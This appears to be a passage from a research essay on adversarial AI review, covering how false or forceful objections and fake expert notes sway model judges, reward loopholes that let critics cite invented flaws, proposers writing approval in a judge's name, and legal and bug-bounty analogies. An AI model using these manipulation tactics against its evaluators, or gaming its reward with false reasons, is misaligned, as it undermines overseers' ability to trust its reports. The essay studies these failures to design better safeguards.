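| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |

A bare assertion worked far better than a complete argument, perhaps partly because it reads like an instruction, which a model trained to obey its user could follow without being convinced. The side-by-side comparison was best at separating good changes from bad ones, with a gap of about 25 points compared with 17 for the assertion. This finding is easy to apply to adversarial review. The judge should read the answer and the objection together in a fresh session, instead of giving a verdict and then being shown an objection to it.

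Critics who aren't aggressive can also be a problem. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) compared polite and authoritative criticism. On questions about cause and effect, the authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers 14.8 percentage points more often, without correcting any more mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers 14.1 points more often, but it also corrected its mistakes 11.2 points more often. The tone made little difference to GPT-4o.

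On arithmetic problems that came with a wrong hint, firm criticism worked better than polite criticism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 95.4% right without criticism, 98.0% after firm criticism and 94.4% after polite criticism. In one problem, it had correctly calculated that some fees exceeded a budget by $9,500. The polite reviewer wondered whether the hint of $11,403 meant that they had missed a setup fee, and the model invented one to reach that figure. The reviewer had repeated the hint as well as being polite, so the error can't be attributed to tone alone. These are also old models defending their own answers, and a judge with no answer to defend may react differently.

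Ordinary explanations can mislead a judge too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on wrong answers. The rate at which they rejected these answers fell by 12.7 points when a plain, plausible explanation was added, and by 12.5 points when the explanation was written to persuade. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording, especially appeals to consistency, could sway models that mark mathematical solutions. But telling a judge to ignore rhetoric, as Kenton and colleagues did, doesn't protect against a false objection written in calm, reasonable prose.

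Critics often label their findings by severity, and a busy judge may look at the critical ones first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how informative these labels are, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Models from other developers marked 70.0% of their true findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false ones. Claude gave those labels to 54.5% of its true findings and 28.2% of its false ones.

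If three findings in ten are real, a severe label raises the chance that a finding is real from 30% to 35% when the finding comes from another developer's model, and to 45% when it comes from the model that wrote the material. The label is therefore a poor reason to believe an objection, although Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, so some of the "false" findings may be genuine defects.

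About 9% of the other models' false findings seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer can make this kind of spurious critique without being dishonest, and a judge with the same gap would find it quite convincing.

### A false note from an expert

Giving the judge tools should help, because it can test a claim instead of weighing how it sounds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. They took the majority of three verdicts on each task, then repeated the process with a note contradicting the majority verdict. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it met, or failed to meet, the requirements.

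This one sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case the agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent anyway because the expert had supposedly found a problem.

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the notes. A note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. "Definitely" worked better than "might", and a note attributed to an expert had more effect than one attributed to another language model. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success, which puts a proposer facing a false accusation at a disadvantage.

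In 67–75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in the database case. They also reversed more often when they had investigated for longer, so telling them to investigate more probably wouldn't help. Smaller judges more often stopped early or made up evidence that supported the note.

A critic in a debate would find it somewhat harder to sway the judge with such a note. The note worked about half as well partway through the record of the agent's work as it did in the judge's instructions, and the judge knows that a critic is a party to the dispute. The rules should still stop a critic from posing as an earlier reviewer, since proposers in the DeepMind experiment learned to write approving remarks in the judge's name.

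The best remedy Brown and colleagues found was a line warning the judge that any earlier verdict might be unreliable. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the warning cut reversals of correct verdicts from 18% to 5% and reversals of incorrect verdicts from 30% to 12%. Whether it helps overall depends on how accurate the judge is by itself. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a note that always contradicts it lowers its accuracy to 72%, and the warning brings it back up to 78%. If a judge is right less than about 58% of the time, it does better without the warning, which would prevent more corrections than mistakes. The researchers wrote the warning knowing which trick it had to counter, so it may work less well against a critic that finds a new one.

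### People who check a critic

There is less evidence about people facing confident but false criticism. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a paper that four conference reviewers had rated 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from a single AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. One paper can't prove much, and the second set of ratings may be closer together simply because all four people had read the same critique. But that is also a concern, because whoever writes the only critique decides which faults everyone thinks about.

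Making people explain their decisions doesn't guarantee that they check. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions about their writing. The most common justification for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, and some students repeated the AI's reasoning. When a suggestion was based on an invalid inference, students who rejected it could usually say what was wrong with it. So a written reason can help show whether somebody checked.

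People with more time and expertise can do better. For example, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, the OpenAI code critic mentioned earlier, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs, describe them, and rank several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves. For code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

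It also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more invented bugs as well as more real problems. McAleese and colleagues managed this tradeoff by sampling 28 critiques and scoring each on its predicted quality plus a bonus for every passage it flagged. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and seldom added any. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented bugs. This is the best evidence that people can filter out false criticism, but the conditions were favorable. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, and nobody had trained CriticGPT to deceive them. An unaided review took them about fifty minutes.

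By October 2025, OpenAI's later reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, too many for that kind of attention. Trębacz and colleagues explain that its predecessor, CriticGPT, was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. Even with little time to reason, the later reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, and extra time mostly reduced its false alarms. If a model can weed out false findings with more effort, a developer can also train a model specifically for that job.

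### Paying for the right reason

This is the idea behind meta-verification, a second review that asks whether the flaws a critic reports exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, introduced it while training models at the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and check mathematical proofs. Their critic listed the problems in a proof and gave it a score s′ of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. Experts had already given each training proof a score s. At first the critic's reward was

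R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the review follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

A critic can earn this reward with a false criticism. Suppose a proof leaves out an essential case and the experts gave it 0. A critic that also gives it 0, but cites an algebra mistake that isn't there, receives the full reward of 1. The critic learns to recognise bad proofs but has no incentive to be truthful about what is wrong with them. *RealCritic* (2025) counts this kind of critique as a failure, along with critiques that confirm every step of a solution and then call the solution wrong.

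Shao and colleagues closed the loophole in stages.

1. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample.
2. They trained a first critic on those scores with the reward above.
3. Experts then scored the critic's reviews, according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade.
4. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give those scores itself.
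5. They continued training the critic, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.

The new reward was

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

In the example, the critic now gets no reward if the meta-verifier detects that the algebra mistake is invented, because the designer multiplies the scores. Averaging them would still give the critic half the reward for a correct grade with a made-up reason.

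The average quality of the reviews, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so some of the increase may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. New expert scores for the final reviews would have been a stronger test.

Shao and colleagues used the same method to reward a proposer for admitting mistakes. When they asked the proposer to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic could easily find flaws. They then gave the proof 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%, scoring the self-assessment on both its grade and its reasons. A proposer with a worthless proof earns nothing by praising it but up to 24% of the reward by describing what is wrong. Fixing the proof still earns far more, so the proposer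 has no incentive to write bad proofs and then admit their flaws.

A critic in a constant-sum debate gains when a proof is rejected, so it has more reason to fool the second reviewer than DeepSeek's critic did, which gained nothing from a rejection. With the manipulated judge described earlier, a bluff succeeds 70% of the time and a true but hard-to-follow objection succeeds 60% of the time, so any penalty large enough to deter the bluff also deters the true objection.

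Suppose the critic is now rewarded only if a second reviewer also confirms the flaw. Suppose too that this reviewer confirms 20% of false objections and 60% of hard but true ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the judge's. A false objection then succeeds 14% of the time and a hard but true one 36%. Any penalty between 0.16 and 0.56 times the reward deters false objections while leaving the critic willing to raise true ones.

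The advantage disappears if the critic learns to fool the reviewer as often as it fools the judge. The bluff would then succeed 49% of the time, more often than the true objection. A second reviewer that is a copy of the judge may fall for the same false objections and so add nothing.

### Who checks the checker

If the critic needs a reviewer, the reviewer seems to need one too. This regress is harmless if each review is easier than the one before. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding it, and they must be right about many objections. A critic looking for one bad step in a hundred-step proof may have to read every step, whereas the reviewer can start with the step the critic named.

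The argument is weaker for omissions and for flaws that nobody can locate, because the reviewer has no step to start from and may have to redo the critic's work.

A meta-verifier also sees only the flaws that the critic reports, so it can catch an invented problem but not an overlooked one. In DeepSeek's training, the expert scores covered this gap, because a critic that praised a bad proof gave it a different score from the experts. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The critic reviewed each proof many times, and several meta-verifications voted on whether to uphold each review that reported a problem. If enough reviews with the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts,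 and found that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgment.

Voting on each reported flaw makes it less likely that an invented one is confirmed, but repeating the review makes it more likely. If a single meta-verification wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time, a majority of five independent ones does so only 6% of the time. But if eight reviews of a sound proof each invent a flaw, there is a 38% chance that the majority vote confirms at least one. Requiring two confirmed flaws reduces this to 7%, at the risk of missing a real flaw that only one review found. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If an invented flaw is plausible enough that one copy of the meta-verifier confirms it, most of the others may confirm it too.

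*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested whether reviewing a review is easier than reviewing the original work. Thirty-two graduates worked on exam questions. Some answered directly, some answered after comparing two other people's solutions, and some after comparing two critiques of those solutions. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91%.

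Much of that rise came from having more people's work to draw on. When Wen and colleagues matched the total effort by taking majority votes at the lower levels, the figures were 82%, 87% and 91%. The final step, from 87% to 91%, amounted to fewer than three of the test's 64 questions, and there was no gain from that step on an English reading test.

Language models had more trouble. When Qwen2.5-14B compared one right solution with one wrong one, it gave the correct answer 56% of the time. It did no better when comparing critiques (56%) or critiques of critiques (52%). When both inputs were wrong, it was right less than 2% of the time. So this model mostly repeated the answers it was given, and adding levels of review couldn't correct an error shared by all the levels below. It is a fairly small model from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at this. But nobody in these experiments was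 trying to deceive the next reviewer, which would make the task harder.

Brown and colleagues tested a simple second reviewer as a defense against their false expert notes. The reviewer had no tools, and it overturned any failing verdict that didn't cite a specific failure the judge had observed. Harmful reversals fell only from 18% to 16%. A reviewer that reads the judge's account without looking at the work can't do much when the judge has found something specific to cite.

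Choosing a different model for the second review may help, because models miss different things. In Song's experiment, a review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer. When Claude reviewed the same material a second time in the same session, it found fewer of the planted errors, and a smaller share of its findings were correct.

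The regress has to stop at something that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. DeepSeek used experts' scores of the first proofs and reviews, and CriticGPT used bugs that contractors had planted. Planted errors are especially useful against manipulative critics if some answers are left unaltered, because a critic that reports a serious flaw in every unaltered answer can then be caught. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on buggy code, since contractors disagreed more about critiques of unaltered code and training on those critiques produced worse critics. As a result, CriticGPT probably got little practice in judging code to be correct.

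## Court rules against baseless and abusive accusations

Courts can't plant errors in a sample of lawsuits to catch dishonest accusers, so they rely on rules about how people may accuse one another. The US federal courts are a useful example because they have changed some of these rules and then surveyed judges about the results. In a civil suit, the plaintiff roughly corresponds to the critic and the defendant to the proposer.

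### Saying exactly what happened

Most federal civil claims can begin with a short, plain account of what happened, but Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires plaintiffs alleging fraud to state the circumstances "with particularity". In *Coward v. JP Morgan Chase Bank* (2012), a federal court in California said this includes the time, place and content of the false statements and the identities of the people involved. A plaintiff who writes only that a bank deceived her will therefore fail. If she writes that a named loan officer told her on 3 March that her interest rate was fixed, the bank can check its records and answer her.

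Rule 9(b) also lets plaintiffs allege malice, intent or knowledge in general terms. A customer knows what the loan officer told her but can't know what he was thinking. Similarly, a critic in adversarial review should have to quote the sentence it disputes but not explain how the proposer came to write it.

The Supreme Court made other claims harder to bring in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Judges now set aside a plaintiff's bare conclusions and ask whether the facts alleged make the claim plausible. If they don't, the judge dismisses the case, usually before the plaintiff can demand documents from the other side. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom the US government detained after the September 11 attacks, alleged that senior officials had approved harsh treatment of detainees because of their religion, race or national origin. Five of the nine justices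 found his allegations about the officials' motives too bare. But the best evidence of those motives was probably in government files, which Iqbal could see only if his case continued.

The legal scholar Benjamin Cooper notes that commentators criticized the *Iqbal* decision for discouraging legitimate suits, giving judges too much discretion and hurting civil rights and employment cases most. A critic with good reason to suspect an answer is wrong but no witness is in a position like Iqbal's, because the judge may dismiss its objection before it can gather evidence. Letting the critic question the proposer first would help, though a dishonest critic could use this to waste time.

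### Limiting prejudice and pressure

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its value as proof. For example, a judge might exclude gruesome photographs of an injury that neither side disputes. Because the dangers must substantially outweigh the value, the rule favours letting evidence in, and a photograph that is only slightly more inflammatory than useful will usually reach the jury.

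Under Rule 611(a), the judge should control how lawyers question witnesses and present evidence in order to help the court find the truth, avoid wasting time, and protect witnesses from harassment. For example, if a lawyer keeps repeating the same accusation, the judge will probably order the lawyer to move on.

These rules are more selective than the word limits that Kenton and colleagues needed, which shorten true and false objections alike. They work partly because a trial judge can keep prejudicial material from the jury. In a typical AI debate, one model reads everything and is told to ignore the rhetoric. A developer could instead have a separate model remove capitals, repeated charges and appeals to authority before the judging model reads the objection, though the screening model might sometimes delete a valid point.

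### When penalties become weapons

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper vouches for it, and the judge may punish a lawyer who had no proper basis for signing. Berman, Hasselbarth and Klidonas (2010) trace how the rule changed in *Report on the 1993 Amendments to the Federal Rule of Civil Procedure*. The original 1937 version threatened discipline only for wilful violations, and it produced about 25 reported cases in 45 years. In 1983 the rule-makers added a duty to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the facts and the law before signing, and required judges to punish violations. At least 6,000 reported cases followed in ten years.

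Many of these disputes had little to do with the original lawsuit. A defendant could now accuse the plaintiff of making a baseless accusation and, if the judge agreed, often recover legal fees. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges in 1990. Its *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) reports that 95% of respondents thought at least some requests for sanctions were themselves groundless, and 31% thought many or most were. Adversarial review would face the same danger if a proposer could earn a reward by persuading the judge that a critique was spurious.

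Critics of the 1983 rule complained that it deterred legitimate suits. In *Environmental Litigation and Rule 11*, Tobias argued that it especially disadvantaged civil rights plaintiffs and their lawyers, because people with few resources can't easily risk a penalty.

The Federal Judicial Center's researchers looked for signs of this in 55,328 cases from five court districts, of which 980 involved Rule 11. Sanctions disputes were proportionally more common in civil rights cases than in contract cases, at an estimated 6.9% and 3.4% in Arizona. But judges were less likely to grant sanctions against civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers, or against those lawyers, than against everyone else. The rates were 7% and 28% in Arizona, and the first group's rate was lower in all five districts, though sometimes only slightly. One researcher read the files of every civil rights case in which a judge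 had imposed sanctions and found none that punished a good-faith argument for changing the law.

This is decent evidence that judges rarely punished reasonable civil rights claims. It can't show how many people decided not to sue, because unfiled suits leave no record. The researchers also found some clear injustices in published appeals. In 19% of the decisions that overturned sanctions, the appeals court ruled that the punished lawyer or party had been right about the underlying legal issue.

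Judges had more confidence in early rulings than in sanctions. Asked about ways to control groundless litigation, 51% rated prompt rulings on motions to dismiss as very effective, compared with 23% for Rule 11 sanctions. The researchers warn that judges may have rated Rule 11 lower because they used it less. Still, an early ruling removes a baseless claim without anyone having to decide whether whoever filed it deserves punishment.

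### Twenty-one days to withdraw

The 1983 rule also discouraged people from admitting mistakes. A plaintiff who dropped a weak claim might seem to admit it had been baseless, so it was often safer to keep defending the claim.

The rule-makers changed this in 1993. Anyone who wants sanctions must now send the other side a motion describing the specific misconduct, then normally wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the other side withdraws or corrects the claim in that time, the motion cannot be filed. Appeals judge Grant has described this as rewarding litigants who admit their mistakes and penalizing those who refuse.

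The revision also made sanctions optional and limited them to what deterrence required. It extended a lawyer's responsibility beyond the day of signing, so a lawyer who keeps arguing for a claim after learning it has no merit can be sanctioned. And it let plaintiffs make factual claims without evidence if they say so openly and are likely to find the evidence on further investigation. Adversarial review could similarly let a critic label an objection a suspicion and receive a fixed budget to look for a witness.

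Letting plaintiffs withdraw without penalty seems to encourage bluffing. Suppose a baseless claim has a 30% chance of scaring the defendant into a settlement worth 10, and otherwise the defendant fights back and the plaintiff pays a penalty of 5. The claim is worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 on average, so a rational plaintiff won't make it. If the plaintiff can withdraw without penalty when the defendant fights back, the claim is worth 3. Yablon, in *Hindsight, Regret, & Safe Harbors* (2004), observed that standard economic theory therefore predicted more frivolous lawsuits after 1993.

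Few judges noticed any such increase. *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, 1995) found that 68% of judges thought groundless litigation was as much of a problem as before the revision, while 14% thought the problem was smaller and 9% thought it was larger. *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges’ Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005) found that 87% of judges preferred the revised rule and 5% preferred the 1983 version. Among judges appointed before 1992, 45% said disputes over Rule 11 had become less common and 5% said they had become more common.

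These are judges' impressions, and a judge may never hear of a baseless claim that ended in a quick settlement. A lawsuit also takes a plaintiff time and money even if they withdraw it, whereas a language model can raise an objection with almost no effort, so it would be risky to let critics withdraw objections without penalty, as plaintiffs can.

A developer can encourage withdrawal while still penalizing it. In the example, any penalty above about 4.3 for a withdrawn claim would deter the bluff. If the penalty is 4.5 for withdrawing and 8 for persisting and losing, the critic has good reason to withdraw once the proposer exposes a mistake, but little reason to bluff.

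People's views on how strict such penalties should be tend to match their interests. Shapard and colleagues asked lawyers whether Rule 11 should deter more groundless filings, even at the expense of some valid ones. Among lawyers who mainly represented defendants, 37% said yes, compared with 11% of those who mainly represented plaintiffs. Among plaintiffs' lawyers, 27% wanted the opposite change, compared with 12% of defendants' lawyers.

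### How much proof an accuser needs

The choice between these two errors also determines how sure a court should be before it upholds an accusation. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, F the cost of upholding a false accusation, and M the cost of rejecting a true one. Upholding the accusation has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pM. The court should therefore uphold it when

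p > F/(F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The formula resembles the critic's threshold for attacking, but here F and M are the harms to everyone affected by the verdict, not the critic's own gains and losses.

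The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff loses if the two sides' accounts seem equally likely. But the accuser doesn't bear the burden on every point. If a lender sues over an unpaid debt, a borrower who claims to have repaid it generally has to prove the repayment, since the borrower should have a receipt. The obscurity objection that Marro and colleagues allow divides the burden similarly, by making the proposer responsible for gaps in its own answer.

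A high standard of proof, like a large penalty for failed objections, can defeat honest critics, while a manipulative critic can meet it by raising the judge's estimate of p. For example, a true but difficult objection that makes the judge 80% sure of a flaw succeeds under the civil standard but fails under Blackstone's.

### Hung juries and the end of "not proven"

A US criminal jury must be unanimous, and if it can't agree, the judge may declare a mistrial. A defendant who expects to lose therefore benefits from confusing even one juror, though the prosecutor can usually retry the case before a new jury, which may undo the benefit.

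If each of 12 jurors independently had a 10% chance of holding out against the rest, 72% of juries would fail to reach a unanimous verdict. But Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2025), in *Beyond doubt*, point out that juries rarely fail to reach a verdict even where the law requires unanimity. Jurors persuade one another, so their final votes are not independent checks. The same is true of votes from several models that have read each other's reasoning.

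Until recently, Scotland had two verdicts of acquittal, "not guilty" and "not proven". They had the same legal effect, and judges did not define either for juries. "Not proven" dates from the seventeenth century, when juries for a time ruled on individual facts instead of on guilt, and it survived after they returned to general verdicts.

The verdict's defenders saw it as protection for the accused. Chalmers and colleagues reply that experiments with mock juries suggest it reduced convictions, but that it may have freed guilty people as well as innocent ones. Jurors regarded it as a lesser kind of acquittal, which is unfair to someone whose guilt nobody has established. They also used it as a compromise to end their discussions early. Allowing ties in adversarial review carries a similar risk, because a judge with a convenient middle option may stop checking too early.

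The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025) abolished the not proven verdict. It also raised the majority needed for conviction from eight of 15 jurors to ten. If fewer than ten favour conviction, the jury must return "not guilty". The Act let ministers set the start date, which the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* gives as 1 January 2026 for new trials. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) says the Society had wanted to keep the verdict as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice. It notes that the new majority is still well below what England and Wales require.

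Oscar Slater's case, one of Scotland's most famous wrongful convictions, shows how much the size of the majority required to convict can matter. In 1909 a jury found him guilty of murder, and he spent more than 18 years in prison. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Jury Research*, nine jurors voted guilty, one not guilty and five not proven. The new majority requirement would have prevented his conviction, though the availability of a third verdict did not.

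Suppose each of 15 jurors independently has a 40% chance of voting to convict an innocent person and a 70% chance of voting to convict a guilty one. The table shows how often the jury would convict. In its last row, a manipulative prosecutor has raised the 40% chance to 60%.

| Accused | Eight votes needed | Ten votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 95% | 72% |
| Innocent | 21% | 3% |
| Innocent, manipulative prosecutor | 79% | 40% |

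A developer who collects several votes from a judge faces the same choice. Requiring a larger majority blocks many false objections, but it also blocks true ones, and a determined manipulator still has a good chance of winning.

### Making the loser pay

In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers. Under the English rule, the loser also pays the winner's legal fees, up to a reasonable limit. This penalizes failed accusations, but its effects differ for large and small claims.

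Suppose a plaintiff could win $100,000 and each side would spend $30,000. If each side pays its own costs, suing is worthwhile when the plaintiff's chance of winning is above 30%. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, the chance has to be above 37.5%, so the rule discourages weak claims. If the plaintiff could win only $20,000, suing is never worthwhile when each side pays its own costs, because the costs exceed the award. Under the English rule, it is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 75%. The English rule therefore helps people with small but strong claims, which a plain fee for every accusation would deter.

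Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that the rule increased plaintiffs' success rate at trial, the average jury award and out-of-court settlements. They concluded that the claims reaching trial or settlement must have been of better quality. Snyder and Hughes (1990) had already found in the Florida data that plaintiffs dropped more claims under the rule, while defendants spent more on the cases that went to trial.

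The conclusion is plausible, since fear of paying extra fees might explain higher settlements but wouldn't by itself make plaintiffs win more often before a jury. However, the remaining claims were better only in that they were easier to win, and some patients with real injuries but unclear evidence probably gave up too. The higher spending is also a concern for adversarial review, where greater stakes could lead both sides to put more effort into persuasion.

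Loser-pays rules are also harder on some litigants than others. In the first example, losing costs the plaintiff $60,000 instead of $30,000. A hospital's insurer can spread such losses over hundreds of cases, but an injured patient with a single case can't.

### Why partisans can inform a judge

All these rules assume that the two sides will be biased. An alternative is to have a neutral investigator look for evidence on both sides, as judges do in inquisitorial systems. Economists have given two main reasons why advocates might do better.

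Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argued that a judge can learn from what each side fails to produce. Suppose half of all accusations are true. An accuser can find proof of a true accusation 80% of the time, and the accused can find disproof of a false one 40% of the time. A neutral investigator whose chance of finding the answer is the average of these, 60%, would guess in the remaining cases and be right 80% of the time overall. In an adversarial hearing, if neither side produces proof, the judge should rule against the accuser, who would probably have found some if the accusation were true. The judge would then decide all of the false accusations and 80% of the true ones correctly, or 90% overall.

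The adversarial hearing's advantage comes from placing the burden of proof on the better-informed side. But it depends on parties being able to hide evidence but not forge it. Suppose an accuser without proof can forge something convincing half the time, and only an accused person with disproof can expose it. The judge now upholds 90% of true accusations but also 30% of false ones, and is right 80% of the time, so the adversarial hearing no longer has any advantage over the neutral investigator.

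*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies the effort of finding evidence. It assumes that a court can't observe how hard someone searches and can base payment only on the resulting decision. Evidence for one side changes the decision, but evidence for both sides cancels out and looks the same as finding nothing. A neutral investigator paid for changing the decision therefore has little reason to look for evidence for the second side.

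Suppose searching one side costs 1 and has a 30% chance of finding something. An investigator who searches one side changes the decision 30% of the time, and one who searches both changes it 42% of the time. To make the second search worth its cost, the court has to pay the investigator 1/0.12, or about 8.3, for each changed decision, which averages 3.5 per case. If the court instead uses two advocates and pays each when the decision goes their way, each succeeds 21% of the time and needs about 4.8 per success, so together they cost only 2 per case. This is a good reason to let a critic specialise in finding flaws instead of asking it for a balanced review, but not to reward it for flaws that don't exist.

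Experiments suggest that a judge sometimes uncovers more than advocates do. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker and colleagues had people try to uncover facts that one party to a dispute was hiding. Questioning by a judge uncovered more when the other party had no clue about those facts, but questioning by the parties worked better when the other party had some clue. This suggests that a critic in adversarial review is most useful when it knows something about where the proposer is likely to have gone wrong. It fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers.

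### Protections that AI debates lack

Court procedure works alongside protections that an AI debate doesn't have. A witness who lies under oath risks prison, which is part of why economists can treat forged evidence as an exception. A lawyer has professional duties and can lose their licence. One lawyer in Atlanta was sanctioned by a judge for a frivolous motion, was also sanctioned in another case, and was then suspended from practice in 1990. A critic in training is constrained only by its reward, so nothing deters it from lying when a lie would raise that reward.

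Developers could partly make up for this by keeping records. In 2004 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have suspended lawyers for a year after three violations of Rule 11 in the same district. Rauma and Willging found that 40% of judges expected this system to cost more to run than it was worth as a deterrent, while 25% expected the opposite. Nearly half thought the system would need a new database. A developer can easily record every objection a critic makes, and can lower the weight the judge gives to critics with a history of false ones. But the record will be reliable only if somebody later finds out which objections were false.

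Courts also allow appeals, which corrected some of the unjust sanctions described above. But appeal judges mostly look for legal mistakes and defer to the trial court on the facts, so an appeal offers limited help to someone who lost because a jury believed a lie.

Wealthy parties can exploit any of these procedures. The other side must spend money to answer each motion, so a company that can afford years of litigation may exhaust an opponent who has a better case. In an AI debate, computing power plays the role of money, and a developer can give both sides the same amount. That removes one source of unfairness, but a critic that is more persuasive than the proposer will still gain more from the same computing power.

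## Bug bounties and deposits: paying people to find faults

A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of security faults in a program. The reporter acts as the critic and the developers as the proposer, and the developers' own security team usually acts as the judge. A failed lawsuit still costs the plaintiff money, but almost anyone can type a fault report in a few minutes and loses very little if it is invalid. Somebody on the team still has to check each invalid report.

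Suppose the reward is $1,000 and each report takes ten minutes to write, takes two hours to assess and has a 2% chance of acceptance. A report is worth $20 on average, so the reporter earns $120 an hour. The team assesses an average of fifty reports to find one real fault, which takes 100 hours. At $50 an hour, each fault costs the team $5,000 in checking and $1,000 in reward. If the reporter values their time at $30 an hour, a report costs $5 to write, and any report with more than a 0.5% chance of acceptance is worth sending.

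The reward in this example is realistic. The security company Sophos says in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that it awarded $59,400 for just over 52 reports in 2025, or about $1,100 each. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the programmer Bram Cohen explains that weak reports used to be tolerable because few people bothered to submit them. Working out a possible attack took much longer than checking it, and answering follow-up questions took further effort. AI tools have removed most of that effort.

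### What happened at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports for years. In April 2019, curl started its bounty with HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many organisations. By July 2025, it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*).

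By then, only about 5% of the reports submitted to curl's bounty that year had proved genuine. About 20% were "AI slop", meaning AI-generated reports of flaws curl didn't have. Three or four people checked each report, for between half an hour and three hours each. At those rates, finding one genuine vulnerability took between 30 and 240 person-hours of checking. Some of the team's seven members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

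Stenberg had already tried bans. In a May 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, he announced that reporters would have to disclose any use of AI and that the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He added that the project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI's help. But reports rose from about two a week to three or four by September, as Stenberg (2025) noted in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

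curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). Reports then fell sharply, but the project had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg wasn't sure how much of the fall was due to ending the rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). When curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, the slop reports did not return, which suggests that the move to GitHub wasn't what had kept them away.

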